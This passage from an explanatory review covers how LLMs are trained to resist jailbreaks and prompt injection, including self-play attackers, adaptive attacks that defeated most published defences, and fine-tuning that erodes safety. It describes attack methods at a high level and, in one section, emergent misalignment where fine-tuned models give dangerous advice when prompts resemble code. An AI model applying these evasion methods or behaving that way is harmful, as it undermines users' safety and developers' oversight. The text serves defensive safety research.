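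Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, train the model on a similar variety of disturbances. They add 64 vectors, one at a time, at layer 10 and record the average change each causes at layer 20. These changes form the columns of a matrix C, and they search for vectors that maximise C's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). This favours changes that are large and different from one another. For example, two columns of length 1 give a norm of 2 if they are at right angles, but only about 1.4 if they are identical. They then train the model to refuse under all 64 vectors.

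The difference was clearest with CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises a request as a coding task. On the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5's average harm score was 0.23 before training, 0.20 after targeted latent adversarial training, 0.19 after ReFAT and 0.06 after Chen and colleagues' method. The older methods did work against GCG, cutting the same model's score under that attack from 0.50 to below 0.07.

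Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety. In one experiment, the 64 most dissimilar vectors out of 512 worked as well as all 512, and both sets worked better than a single targeted disturbance. But they did not try 64 similar vectors, which would have shown more clearly whether the vectors' variety or their number mattered.

### When should protection carry over to text?

Protection should carry over when a written jailbreak changes the activations in a way the training disturbances also covered. Yu and colleagues' experiment with the refusal feature is the best evidence that this happens, since four very different kinds of jailbreak depended on the same shift in activations. But the experiment used models that had not yet received the new training. Once a model no longer relies on the refusal feature, attackers may find prompts that work in other ways.

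The failures of ReFAT fit this account. Some GCG prompts that still worked made the model answer in Italian or very informal English, while Yu and colleagues had calculated the feature from ordinary English requests. They suggest using a wider range of language. However, Chen and colleagues found that all the older methods they tested more than halved the harm score for multilingual attacks on Qwen2.5.

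Xhonneux and colleagues found a more general reason for optimism in versions of Gemma trained with different disturbance sizes, where resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to GCG had a correlation of 0.99. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four versions, all of one model. Protection also carried over more reliably to GCG than to other attacks, so the correlation might not hold for PAIR.

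Fu and Wang approached the question mathematically, using a one-layer model like the one in the theory of short suffixes. They train it with disturbed embeddings and then attack its original inputs, shifting M of its N examples by up to ρ each. They prove that the error R satisfies

R ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The σ values measure how much the embedding table stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so training on larger disturbances of the embeddings lowers the bound for attacks on the inputs. But as in the earlier theory, this is partly because training shrinks the model's answers towards zero. The bound allows for the resulting error in its O(1) term, which does not shrink as ε grows.

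### Too small and too large

If the disturbance is too small, the model keeps refusing without having to learn anything. Its direction also matters. In one of Chen and colleagues' searches, random vectors produced harmful output 17% of the time, and improving the vectors over a few steps raised this to about 70%.

If the disturbance is too large, it stops resembling a jailbreak. When Chen and colleagues raised its strength on Qwen2.5 from 5 to 15, the disturbed outputs became more harmful and the trained model became more robust. Above 15, the outputs became more varied but less harmful. The trained model became slightly less robust, refused more harmless requests and gave less useful answers. The right strength also depends on the model, since they used 15 for Qwen2.5 but only 1.5 for Llama 3 and Mistral.

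Xhonneux and colleagues saw a steadier trade-off on Gemma, where larger disturbances increased robustness and lowered MMLU scores. At the extreme, the model was very robust but no longer useful. Casper and colleagues tried to keep disturbances realistic by limiting each activation to the range seen in the same batch of undisturbed examples. This limit excludes extreme individual values but still allows unnatural combinations of ordinary ones.

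### Results from other teams

Later researchers have rerun the 2024 methods, usually to compare them with their own. CAT still reduced the success of most attacks, but by very different amounts. After CAT, PAIR succeeded against Mistral 77.5% of the time in Xhonneux and colleagues' test, 45.7% in Yu and colleagues' and 12.2% in Fu and Wang's. The teams used different training settings, requests and judges.

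Fu and Wang's low figure came with a large loss of usefulness. A judge preferred Mistral's answers to those of the old Davinci003 model 91% of the time before CAT, but only 16% afterwards. The low figure may partly reflect this, since a model that gives worse answers in general also gives worse answers to attackers. Fu and Wang's own version of CAT, which evens out the singular values of the embedding table, raised Mistral's win rate from 16% to 29%. It raised Vicuna's from 37% to 65%, but PAIR's success rate against Vicuna also roughly doubled, from 7.8% to 16%.

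Estimates of over-refusal differ too. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training answered 98% of safe questions from XSTest. Chen and colleagues trained their own version and tested it on OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that look harmful. It refused 38% of them, up from 10% before training. Their own method lowered this to 20%, but they had trained on other prompts from OR-Bench, which may have helped.

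Stronger attacks have exposed larger gaps. Hu and colleagues' diffusion-model prompts, for example, broke Llama 3 models that had undergone CAT or latent adversarial training on most harmful behaviours. Attackers who have a model's parameters can also disturb its activations, which is outside the threat model that Casper and colleagues had in mind. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* describes an attack of this kind that raised the rate of harmful answers from 6% to over 70% across 12 hardened models, some designed to resist such manipulation. A company can prevent that attack by keeping its model on its own servers, but once it publishes the parameters, anyone can try it.

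## Does the protection hold against attackers who adapt to it?

Researchers usually test a new defence with attacks that existed before they designed it, but a real attacker can study the defence and look for something it misses. When researchers from several AI companies and universities did this in 2025, they broke nearly every defence they tried, including three that rely on training against known kinds of attack. Models trained against an attacker that improves alongside them have done better, though mostly in tests that used familiar kinds of attack.

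### Why a fixed test overstates protection

Suppose a developer tests a model with 100 stored attacks and two succeed, a success rate of 2%. An attacker who notices which two worked can use them every time. If they also work for other requests, the attacker will succeed far more often than 2% of the time. In terms of Mądry and colleagues' formula, the fixed test measures an average over a list of attacks, while the attacker looks for the maximum over everything the threat model allows.

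An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against a specific defence. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini model to ignore prompt injections, such as instructions hidden in an email. When they replayed old attacks, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, but two adaptive attacks still succeeded 53.6% and 94.6% of the time.

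The training cut attack success by about 47% on average. But the same algorithms generated both the training and the test attacks, so the model had already practised on the kinds of attack it was tested on.

Simpler defences did worse. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes methods that worked well against basic attacks but much less well once the attacker learned to get round them. One was Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. The company warns that testing only with static attacks gives "a false sense of security".

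### Blind mutation and deliberate planning

In antigenic drift, an influenza virus mutates at random, and the versions that spread are those that evade existing antibodies. Each intermediate version must be able to infect people, or its lineage dies out. Someone attacking a model, by contrast, can read a paper about the defence, work out what it fails to cover and rewrite the whole prompt at once. If they have a copy of the model, they can also make hundreds of failed attempts in private, so the developer may see only the finished attack.

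One experiment gives a rough idea of how much attackers gain by planning around a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON, a defence that runs a model twice with different tasks and compares its actions to detect hidden instructions. They used a language model to alter prompts, kept the most successful ones and repeated the process. This search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it works.

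Trial and error was therefore enough to defeat MELON in most cases, and attackers who knew how the defence worked overcame most of the protection that remained. A virus can adapt only by trial and error, which is why drift can be slow.

### Twelve defences tested again

MELON was one of 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, such as evolutionary search or a language model trained by reinforcement learning. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

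Three of the defences train a model on adversarial examples. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, which protects against prompt injection, succeeded 2% of the time on the static version of AgentDojo, a test for assistants that use software tools. The adaptive search raised that rate to 96%. StruQ, also designed to stop prompt injection, failed in every case the researchers tried. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, failed on all the HarmBench requests, although GCG had succeeded against it only 3% of the time in Hu and colleagues' tests.

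Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on fixed or weak attacks does not generalise and fails quickly when attackers adapt. They compare this with the history of image classifiers and, like researchers in that field, make an exception for training that searches for new attacks as the model changes, such as Mądry and colleagues' method. This training can give meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

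This conclusion combines two limitations that the image experiments separate. An attack can be fixed, meaning developers prepare it once and reuse it, or weak, meaning the search for it was brief. Wong and colleagues used a brief, one-step attack but recomputed it against the current network every time, and their best network was almost as robust as one trained on thorough attacks. Nasr and colleagues cite that work as evidence that training on weak attacks fails, but it fits better with the view that brief attacks can be good enough if they are recomputed as the model changes.

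Circuit Breakers also fits the group less well, because it works on a model's internal processing rather than simply teaching it to refuse a list of attacks. The case against training on a fixed set of attacks therefore rests more on SecAlign and StruQ.

Searching for attacks during training is not always enough either. Data Sentinel, another of the 12 defences, detects prompt injections. Its developers trained it with a minimax objective, of the same general form as Mądry and colleagues' formula, to make it sensitive to attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues still bypassed it every time, and the protected model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Their attack redefined the task in harmless-looking terms, which the search during training had presumably not covered.

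### How much must the attacker spend?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could be broken, and they leave it to future research to measure how much an attack requires. They argue that developers shouldn't call a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours. That is a reasonable standard when one successful attack would be very harmful, such as one that helps someone make a weapon. But a 96% success rate after a long search is weak evidence of what an attacker could do in ten minutes.

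The researchers accept part of this argument for filters, which check a model's inputs or outputs. Their attacks got past every filter they tested, but they still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers. Adversarial training could be useful in the same way. Google DeepMind says its aim in training Gemini is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

Whether making attacks more expensive helps depends on the starting price. Shi and colleagues report that their attacks cost under $10, so most criminals could still afford them at ten times the price. In Howe and colleagues' experiments on small classifiers, the compute needed to attack also grew more slowly than the compute needed to defend.

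Public contests provide some evidence that attacks now take more effort. In the first contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in September 2024, some open models failed within minutes, and skilled contestants could usually jailbreak the models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Fortune that the companies had since made their models substantially more robust and that fewer people were now able and willing to attack them (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

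Better defences only partly explain the smaller number of attackers. Contestants used to attack chatbots and now attack agents that browse the web and use tools, which takes more technical skill to set up. Fredrikson also believes an undergraduate without a technical background could become competent without years of practice. Repeated attempts still make attacks more likely to succeed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on the Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100.

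### Training the attacker and defender together

Fixed attacks become less useful for training as a model improves. Self-play training avoids this by training an attacker and a defender against each other. The attacker earns a reward when an attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it. This is another way to approximate the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' formula, but here the attacker is a model that learns, so it can apply what worked on one prompt to the next.

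Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a plain request to get past the defender, which then answers the rewritten version. Another model judges whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the defender refused. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins points for getting the defender to refuse one of those, which discourages over-refusal.

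The researchers support the method with a result from game theory. In a simplified version of the game, the two sides compete over one score r, which runs from −1 to 1:

min_A max_D E[ r(a, d) ]

Here A and D are the attacker's and defender's strategies, a is the attacker's prompt, and d is the defender's answer. A negative score means the answer is unsafe, and a plain refusal scores 0. Suppose the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender could always score 0 by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If some prompt produced a negative score, the attacker could do better by sending it every time, which would bring the average below 0 and contradict the equilibrium. So at equilibrium, every prompt gets a safe answer.

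Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. The result also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct and that the attacker would find any prompt that works. A real attacker may stop finding new attacks while the defender still has weaknesses. From the outside, this looks the same as a defender with no weaknesses left, because attacks stop succeeding in both cases.

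### Self-play compared with a fixed set of attacks

To test whether the evolving attacker mattered, Liu and colleagues trained two versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the same reinforcement learning method. One played against itself, while the other learned only to defend, against a fixed set of attacks. They also repeated both types of training with ordinary questions and answers mixed in, to keep the model useful.

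The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on four sets of jailbreaks. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers over those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on ordinary questions.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 22.5% |
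| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary examples | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary examples | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 38.1% |

Without the ordinary examples, self-play protected better than training on fixed attacks on all four sets, but both versions of the model became much less useful. With them, self-play still did better on three sets and tied on DAN. Self-play alone took 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks because the model had to write new prompts during training. On a Llama model, the two methods took almost the same time once ordinary examples were included, so longer training probably doesn't fully explain self-play's advantage.

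The model trained on fixed attacks had scored better during training, so a developer comparing training scores would have picked the wrong model. The fixed-attack model quickly became almost perfect at resisting the attacks it practised on, while the self-play model improved more slowly against an opponent that was also improving.

However, the four test sets are also fixed. When Liu and colleagues tested the models against attackers that adapt, they compared the self-play models only with the original models, not with the versions trained on fixed attacks. The experiment shows that self-play protects better than fixed training against unfamiliar stored jailbreaks, but its advantage might be larger or smaller against an attacker that adapts.

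### Is the training attacker too weak?

The tests with adaptive attackers suggest that the attacker used in training was too weak to prepare the model for the hardest cases. On the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play halved PAIR's success rate, from 21.8% to 10.8%, but reduced X-Teaming's only from 76% to 66%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, X-Teaming's success rate fell only from 88% to 80%.

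X-Teaming uses GPT-4o to plan an attack and a 32-billion-parameter model to carry it out over several messages. The self-play attacker was smaller and wrote a single message. Either difference could explain the result, and the experiment did not test them separately.

The self-play attacker also used a narrow range of tactics. Liu and colleagues classified its attacks using a list of 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker used no tactic for more than 30% of its attacks, but they were still only as varied as an even mix of 4.6 tactics.

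OpenAI has tried to solve both problems with scale. It built GPT-Red, its automated attacker, from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. In preliminary runs with one defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow range of tactics. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths, which rewards an attacker for finding each one's weakness. Attacks that an early version found against one of nine models often failed against the other eight.

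OpenAI also compared self-play with training against fixed attackers. One fixed attacker was a language model instructed to attack. A second could also test its attacks on the defender and revise them before submitting one. Models trained against either attacker were less robust on held-out tests than models trained by self-play. The second attacker adapts to the defender within each attempt but doesn't learn from one attempt to the next, so the result suggests that training against an attacker that learns across attempts improves robustness in a way that more searching within each attempt does not.

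### Training on the weaker half

OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-5.6 directly tested whether training on weaker attacks protects against stronger ones. The company measured how often each attack in a set from GPT-Red succeeded against a model over several trials. It then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. The model resisted more than 50% of attacks in this test and in others that used unfamiliar tasks, and its best result was 89%.

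Training on the weaker attacks gave substantial protection but left plenty of room for failure. The two halves also came from the same attacker, so a weak attack may often have been a clumsier version of a strong one, much as a weakened virus in a vaccine keeps most of its antigens. OpenAI did not report how well a model trained on the stronger half would have done, so its results don't show how much protection was lost by training on weaker attacks.

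OpenAI then let GPT-Red adapt to GPT-5.6 in scenarios based on a public contest from 2025. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded, even without the extra safeguards used when the model is deployed. But GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The corrected results, which fixed one grading error, also showed that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack human contestants had written for the same contest. Those contestants had targeted older models and had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6.

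A newly trained attacker can break a model that learned to resist its predecessor. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red could defeat nearly every model up to GPT-5.5, even though the company had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.3. That training gave some protection, since GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new release, but the earlier attackers were too weak to prepare those models for GPT-Red. GPT-Red could also be too weak to prepare models for later attackers.

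People may also find attacks that GPT-Red would not. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human contestants. But a year earlier, Nasr and colleagues found that people did better than an automated search. On a selection of their tests, the people in their competition collectively broke every case, while the search broke 69%. GPT-Red is probably much better than that search, but hundreds of people working on the same problem are also a stronger opponent than one person.

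OpenAI cautions that its result does not mean GPT-Red is generally a better attacker than people, who may think of entirely new kinds of attack. GPT-Red has also had less practice with images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks that ask for harmful content. It is a strong attacker for the prompt injections it trained on most, but is less useful for testing whether a model can resist other attacks.

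### Retraining models that are already in use

If no training attacker can anticipate everything, developers can keep finding new attacks and training on them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for its web-browsing agent. When its automated attacker discovers a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated model, focusing on the attacks that the current one fails to resist, and releases the update to all users. OpenAI can also imitate techniques it sees real attackers using. The automated attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot, so it has a better chance of finding a weakness first.

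OpenAI gave no before-and-after figures for that update, but it and Anthropic have since published some for their main models. Anthropic trains its Claude models on prompt injections hidden in simulated web pages and rewards the models for ignoring the injected instructions. It then tests the models with an adaptive attacker that gets 100 attempts in each scenario. OpenAI reports how often its models refuse jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results from a Gray Swan test in which the attacker had 15 attempts.

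| Test | Attack success, earlier model | Attack success, later model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Over 95% (GPT-5.1) | Under 10% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | OpenAI |
| Cyberattack jailbreaks not refused | 41% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI |
| Injections in a web browser, without other safeguards | 13.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) | Anthropic |
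| General injections, 15 attempts | 5.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 2.0% (Claude Opus 5) | The Decoder |

The first row is the clearest example of retraining on a newly found attack. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this kind of injection, OpenAI trained later models on GPT-Red's attacks, and the injections mostly stopped working. The other rows compare models that differ in many ways, so retraining may account for only part of the improvement. Newer models are also not always better protected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same 13.8% failure rate as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

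Safeguards outside the model can protect it more than its training does. Anthropic improved its filters and changed what happens when they detect an attack, which reduced the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. That is a larger proportional drop than the drop from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

The Decoder reports that no attack on the later Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and Anthropic lists resistance to prompt injection as the model's largest improvement in its safety tests for agents. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could be about 2%. Attackers do not choose their scenarios at random, so their success rate could be higher.

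Developers also keep old attacks for later tests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), before releasing GPT-6 Astra the company checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 GPU, or about 80 years, to search for universal jailbreaks, which work for many requests. It planned to continue automated testing after release and to reproduce, fix and retest any reported jailbreaks.

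### Comparison with seasonal vaccines

This routine resembles the yearly update of influenza vaccines. In both cases, protection against the old threat may be as good as ever, but the threat has changed, and no update is meant to be the last. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, and OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it.

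Developers have some advantages over vaccine makers. They can use an automated attacker to produce new attacks before anyone uses them, while vaccine makers mostly have to choose strains by watching which viruses are spreading. Developers can also update a hosted model for every user at once.

AI companies are at a disadvantage compared with vaccine makers because attackers can adapt faster than a virus. A new influenza strain needs time to arise and spread, and people can benefit from a vaccine for a season even if it will be out of date the next year. An attacker can start testing a new model on the day of its release and share a successful prompt with thousands of others within hours. How long an update remains useful therefore depends on how hard the next attack is to find, which the companies' before-and-after figures do not measure.

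## Does the protection survive later training of the model?

A model can lose its resistance to jailbreaks even if attackers keep using the same prompts. Developers and users often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on new examples to teach it a task or a style. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that adversarial training adjusted, so it can undo some of the protection. This is closer to waning immunity than to antigenic drift, because the model has changed rather than the attack. Repeating the old safety training might be enough to repair a fine-tuned model, whereas a new attack calls for new training examples.

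A company that keeps its model on its own servers can test each version before release. It has less control if it lets customers fine-tune the model on their own examples, and none once it publishes the parameters. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that were derived from four small open ones. Organisations can reuse such models without repeating the original safety training. Some developers adapted the models for ordinary tasks such as coding, and others deliberately removed the refusals.

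### Harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when none of the new examples are harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and both models became less safe. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) calls the increase in harmful output "non-trivial", and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites evidence that the damage depends on which harmless examples the training includes.

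Other researchers found little or no damage. In *One Leak Away* (2025), six models kept their safety training "largely intact" after one pass through the training data for various tasks. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) likewise found in *Vaccine* that harmless examples alone did not break down a model's safety training. One of their models gave unsafe answers to 43.8% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 42.4% after learning to label 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative.

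The type of task may help explain the disagreement. Alpaca and Dolly teach a model to follow all kinds of instructions, which could make it more compliant in general, but labelling film reviews has little to do with how a model answers requests. The amount of repetition does not explain the disagreement, since Qi and colleagues went through the data once in their main experiment, while Huang and colleagues went through the film reviews 20 times.

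These experiments mostly concern general safety training, so they don't show whether resistance from adversarial training lasts longer. A fine-tuned model might still refuse plain harmful requests after becoming easier to jailbreak. It can also keep the original model's weaknesses. *One Leak Away* reports that attackers with access to the original model could use it to develop jailbreaks that worked on the fine-tuned versions.

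### Harmful examples and embedding drift

A small number of harmful examples can do more damage. Huang and colleagues studied a company that fine-tunes its model on whatever customers upload. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to give safe answers to harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on film reviews with some harmful questions and answers mixed in. The model gave unsafe answers more often as they included more harmful examples. Its accuracy on film reviews hardly changed, so a company that checked only the customer's task would not notice the problem.

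To see what had changed inside the model, they ran the safety-training examples through it before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations, which they call hidden embeddings. The distance between the two sets grew with the share of harmful examples. Huang and colleagues named this harmful embedding drift. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW, the output becomes

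(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

The last term is the drift. Huang and colleagues suggest that the altered activations no longer carry the information the model needs to recognise a harmful request and answer it safely.

In one run, the drift began to grow rapidly after about 1,000 training steps, and the loss on the safety examples rose after about 1,500. That order fits the explanation that the drift caused the loss to rise, but does not prove it, because the same parameter changes could have caused both.

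### Training against a simulated drift

Huang and colleagues' method, Vaccine, prepares the model for this drift during the original safety training. The company cannot know what customers will upload, so it simulates the effect by disturbing the activations:

min_w max_{‖ε‖≤ρ} (1/N) Σᵢ L(f_{w,ε}(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here w stands for the model's parameters, and the N training examples pair harmful requests xᵢ with safe answers yᵢ. The disturbance ε has a separate part for each layer, and ρ limits the combined size of these parts. The inner level searches for the disturbance that most disrupts the model's safe answers, and the outer level adjusts the parameters so that the model gives those answers despite the disturbance.

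This is almost the same calculation as in latent adversarial training, but the disturbance represents a future change to the model instead of a jailbreak. Vaccine finds it in one step. If g_l is the gradient of the loss at layer l, and g is the list of all the layers' gradients, the disturbance at that layer is

ε_l = ρ · g_l / ‖g‖

In a model with two layers whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, ‖g‖ is 5. With ρ = 2, the disturbances have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, so the layer that affects the loss more gets the larger disturbance.

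As with images, carefully chosen disturbances worked better than random noise. With one setting, Vaccine reduced unsafe answers to 49.0% and kept 93.6% accuracy on film reviews. Random disturbances, at one setting, left 56.0% of answers unsafe and cut accuracy to 73.8%.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | No safety training | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
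|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 1% | 65.6% | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| 5% | 81.0% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 77.6% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| 20% | 79.2% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

Vaccine's advantage over ordinary safety training was largest, at 9.8 percentage points, when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. At 20%, it was only 3.4 points. Vaccine delayed the loss of protection during fine-tuning but did not prevent it. With 5% harmful data, the Vaccine model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 41.4% after 500 examples to 55.4% after 2,500.

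The models were also not very safe before any fine-tuning, when even the Vaccine model answered 43.8% of harmful requests unsafely. Oddly, the model without safety training gave the fewest unsafe answers when the models were fine-tuned only on film reviews (the top row of the table), so the measure must depend on something besides safety training.

Vaccine roughly doubles the time for each step of safety training, but the company has to do this training only once for all its customers. Huang and colleagues measured very little increase in memory use, but *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) describes the increase as significant and proposes disturbing only some of the layers.

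### When is a model immunised?

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out what a defence of this kind should achieve. They assume that the attacker has a limited budget for training, too small to build a comparable model from scratch. They list four conditions:

- **Resistance:** harmful fine-tuning should not push the model's harmfulness above a limit φ that the defender chooses. Resistance is strong if this holds however long the attacker trains, and weak if the attacker can exceed the limit but needs many training steps to do it.
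- **Stability:** the model should remain about as good at harmless tasks as it was before immunisation, and should not become easier to jailbreak.
- **Generalisation:** the protection should hold against harmful data that the defender did not use. Ideally it extends to other kinds of harm as well as to new examples of the same kind.
- **Trainability:** users should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the usual number of steps. This condition is optional, but without it, people with no bad intentions would have a reason to remove the protection.

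Strong resistance means that

f(M_t) ≤ φ for every number of training steps t

where M_t is the model after t steps of harmful fine-tuning and f measures its harmfulness. Weak resistance may still be useful if passing the limit takes more training than the attacker can afford.

Rosati and colleagues recommend setting the harmfulness limit, φ, at the safety-trained model's level before the attack, which would be 43.8% for the Vaccine model. The model stays under this limit after training on 1,000 examples of which 5% are harmful, but exceeds it if the harmful share rises to 10% or the number of examples rises to 1,500. It therefore has weak resistance at best.

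These four conditions concern attackers who retrain a model. Rosati and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a separate problem that developers must also solve, so a model could meet all four and still be as easy to jailbreak as before.

### Immunised models and unexpected training data

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* reports experiments in which four immunisation methods did not generalise well enough. IMMA is meant to stop an image generator from learning one artist's style, and MIMA is meant to do the same for several styles at once. CondNum slows a classifier's learning of a forbidden task. CLAMP is designed to keep even long fine-tuning from making much progress, and the researchers tested it on image generators, classifiers and language models.

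They measured protection by fine-tuning an immunised model and the original in the same way and comparing the results:

protection = 100 × (U_original − U_immunised) / U_original

U is the model's performance on the forbidden task after fine-tuning. If the original reaches 50% and the immunised model reaches 40%, protection is 20%. A negative figure means the immunised model learned the task better than the original did.

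In the table, the expected data are those used in the methods' original tests. The researchers then changed the data, in most cases specifically to overcome the defence. The classifier tests used harmless tasks, such as recognising cars or flowers, in place of forbidden ones.

| Method | Forbidden tasks | Protection with expected data | Protection with changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | Five artists' styles | 17.6% to 23.6% | −1.5% to 12.9% |
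| CLAMP | Five artists' styles | 18.4% to 40.1% | 6.4% to 31.9% |
| MIMA | Four groups of styles | 15.6% to 25.6% | 5.2% to 12.2% |
| CondNum | Four recognition tasks | 4.7% to 35.6% | −2.3% to 26.6% |

The effect was larger in language models. The researchers applied CLAMP to three small models of 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on the expected harmful data, the immunised models gave harmful answers to 0.56% to 4.81% of requests, depending on the model and on which of two automatic judges graded the answers. After fine-tuning on strengthened data, they did so for 59.84% to 82.34% of requests.

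Failed immunisation explains only part of the increase, because the strengthened data also made the original models more harmful. For one model, the first judge rated 59.84% of answers as harmful with immunisation and 57.76% without it. Protection fell from 79.6% on the expected data to −3.6% on the strengthened data. But the figures for the expected data imply that the original version of this model gave harmful answers only about 6% of the time. The expected attack was therefore weak even against an unprotected model, which makes the 79.6% protection less impressive.

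Protection still fell well below its original level in almost every case, even when the researchers immunised image generators using a wider range of prompts or the attacker's own training settings. The methods had overfitted to the simulated attacker, much as an image classifier can learn to resist only the one-step attack used in its training. The researchers tested only small language models and did not test Vaccine, so larger models or other methods might do better.

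### Can more safety training repair the damage?

If fine-tuning makes a model less safe, more safety training can make it pass ordinary tests without removing what it learned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice.

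Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The models could then behave well on standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt contained reminders of code. Mixing the two kinds of data had a similar effect. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answers as Python code.

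This experiment is about removing bad behaviour, not restoring resistance to jailbreaks. It still suggests that developers who repair a fine-tuned model should test it on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, because problems may persist on those prompts after disappearing on others.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, another method with a name from medicine, tries to stop a model from picking up bad behaviour during fine-tuning. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training examples included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English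 but still often used capitals.

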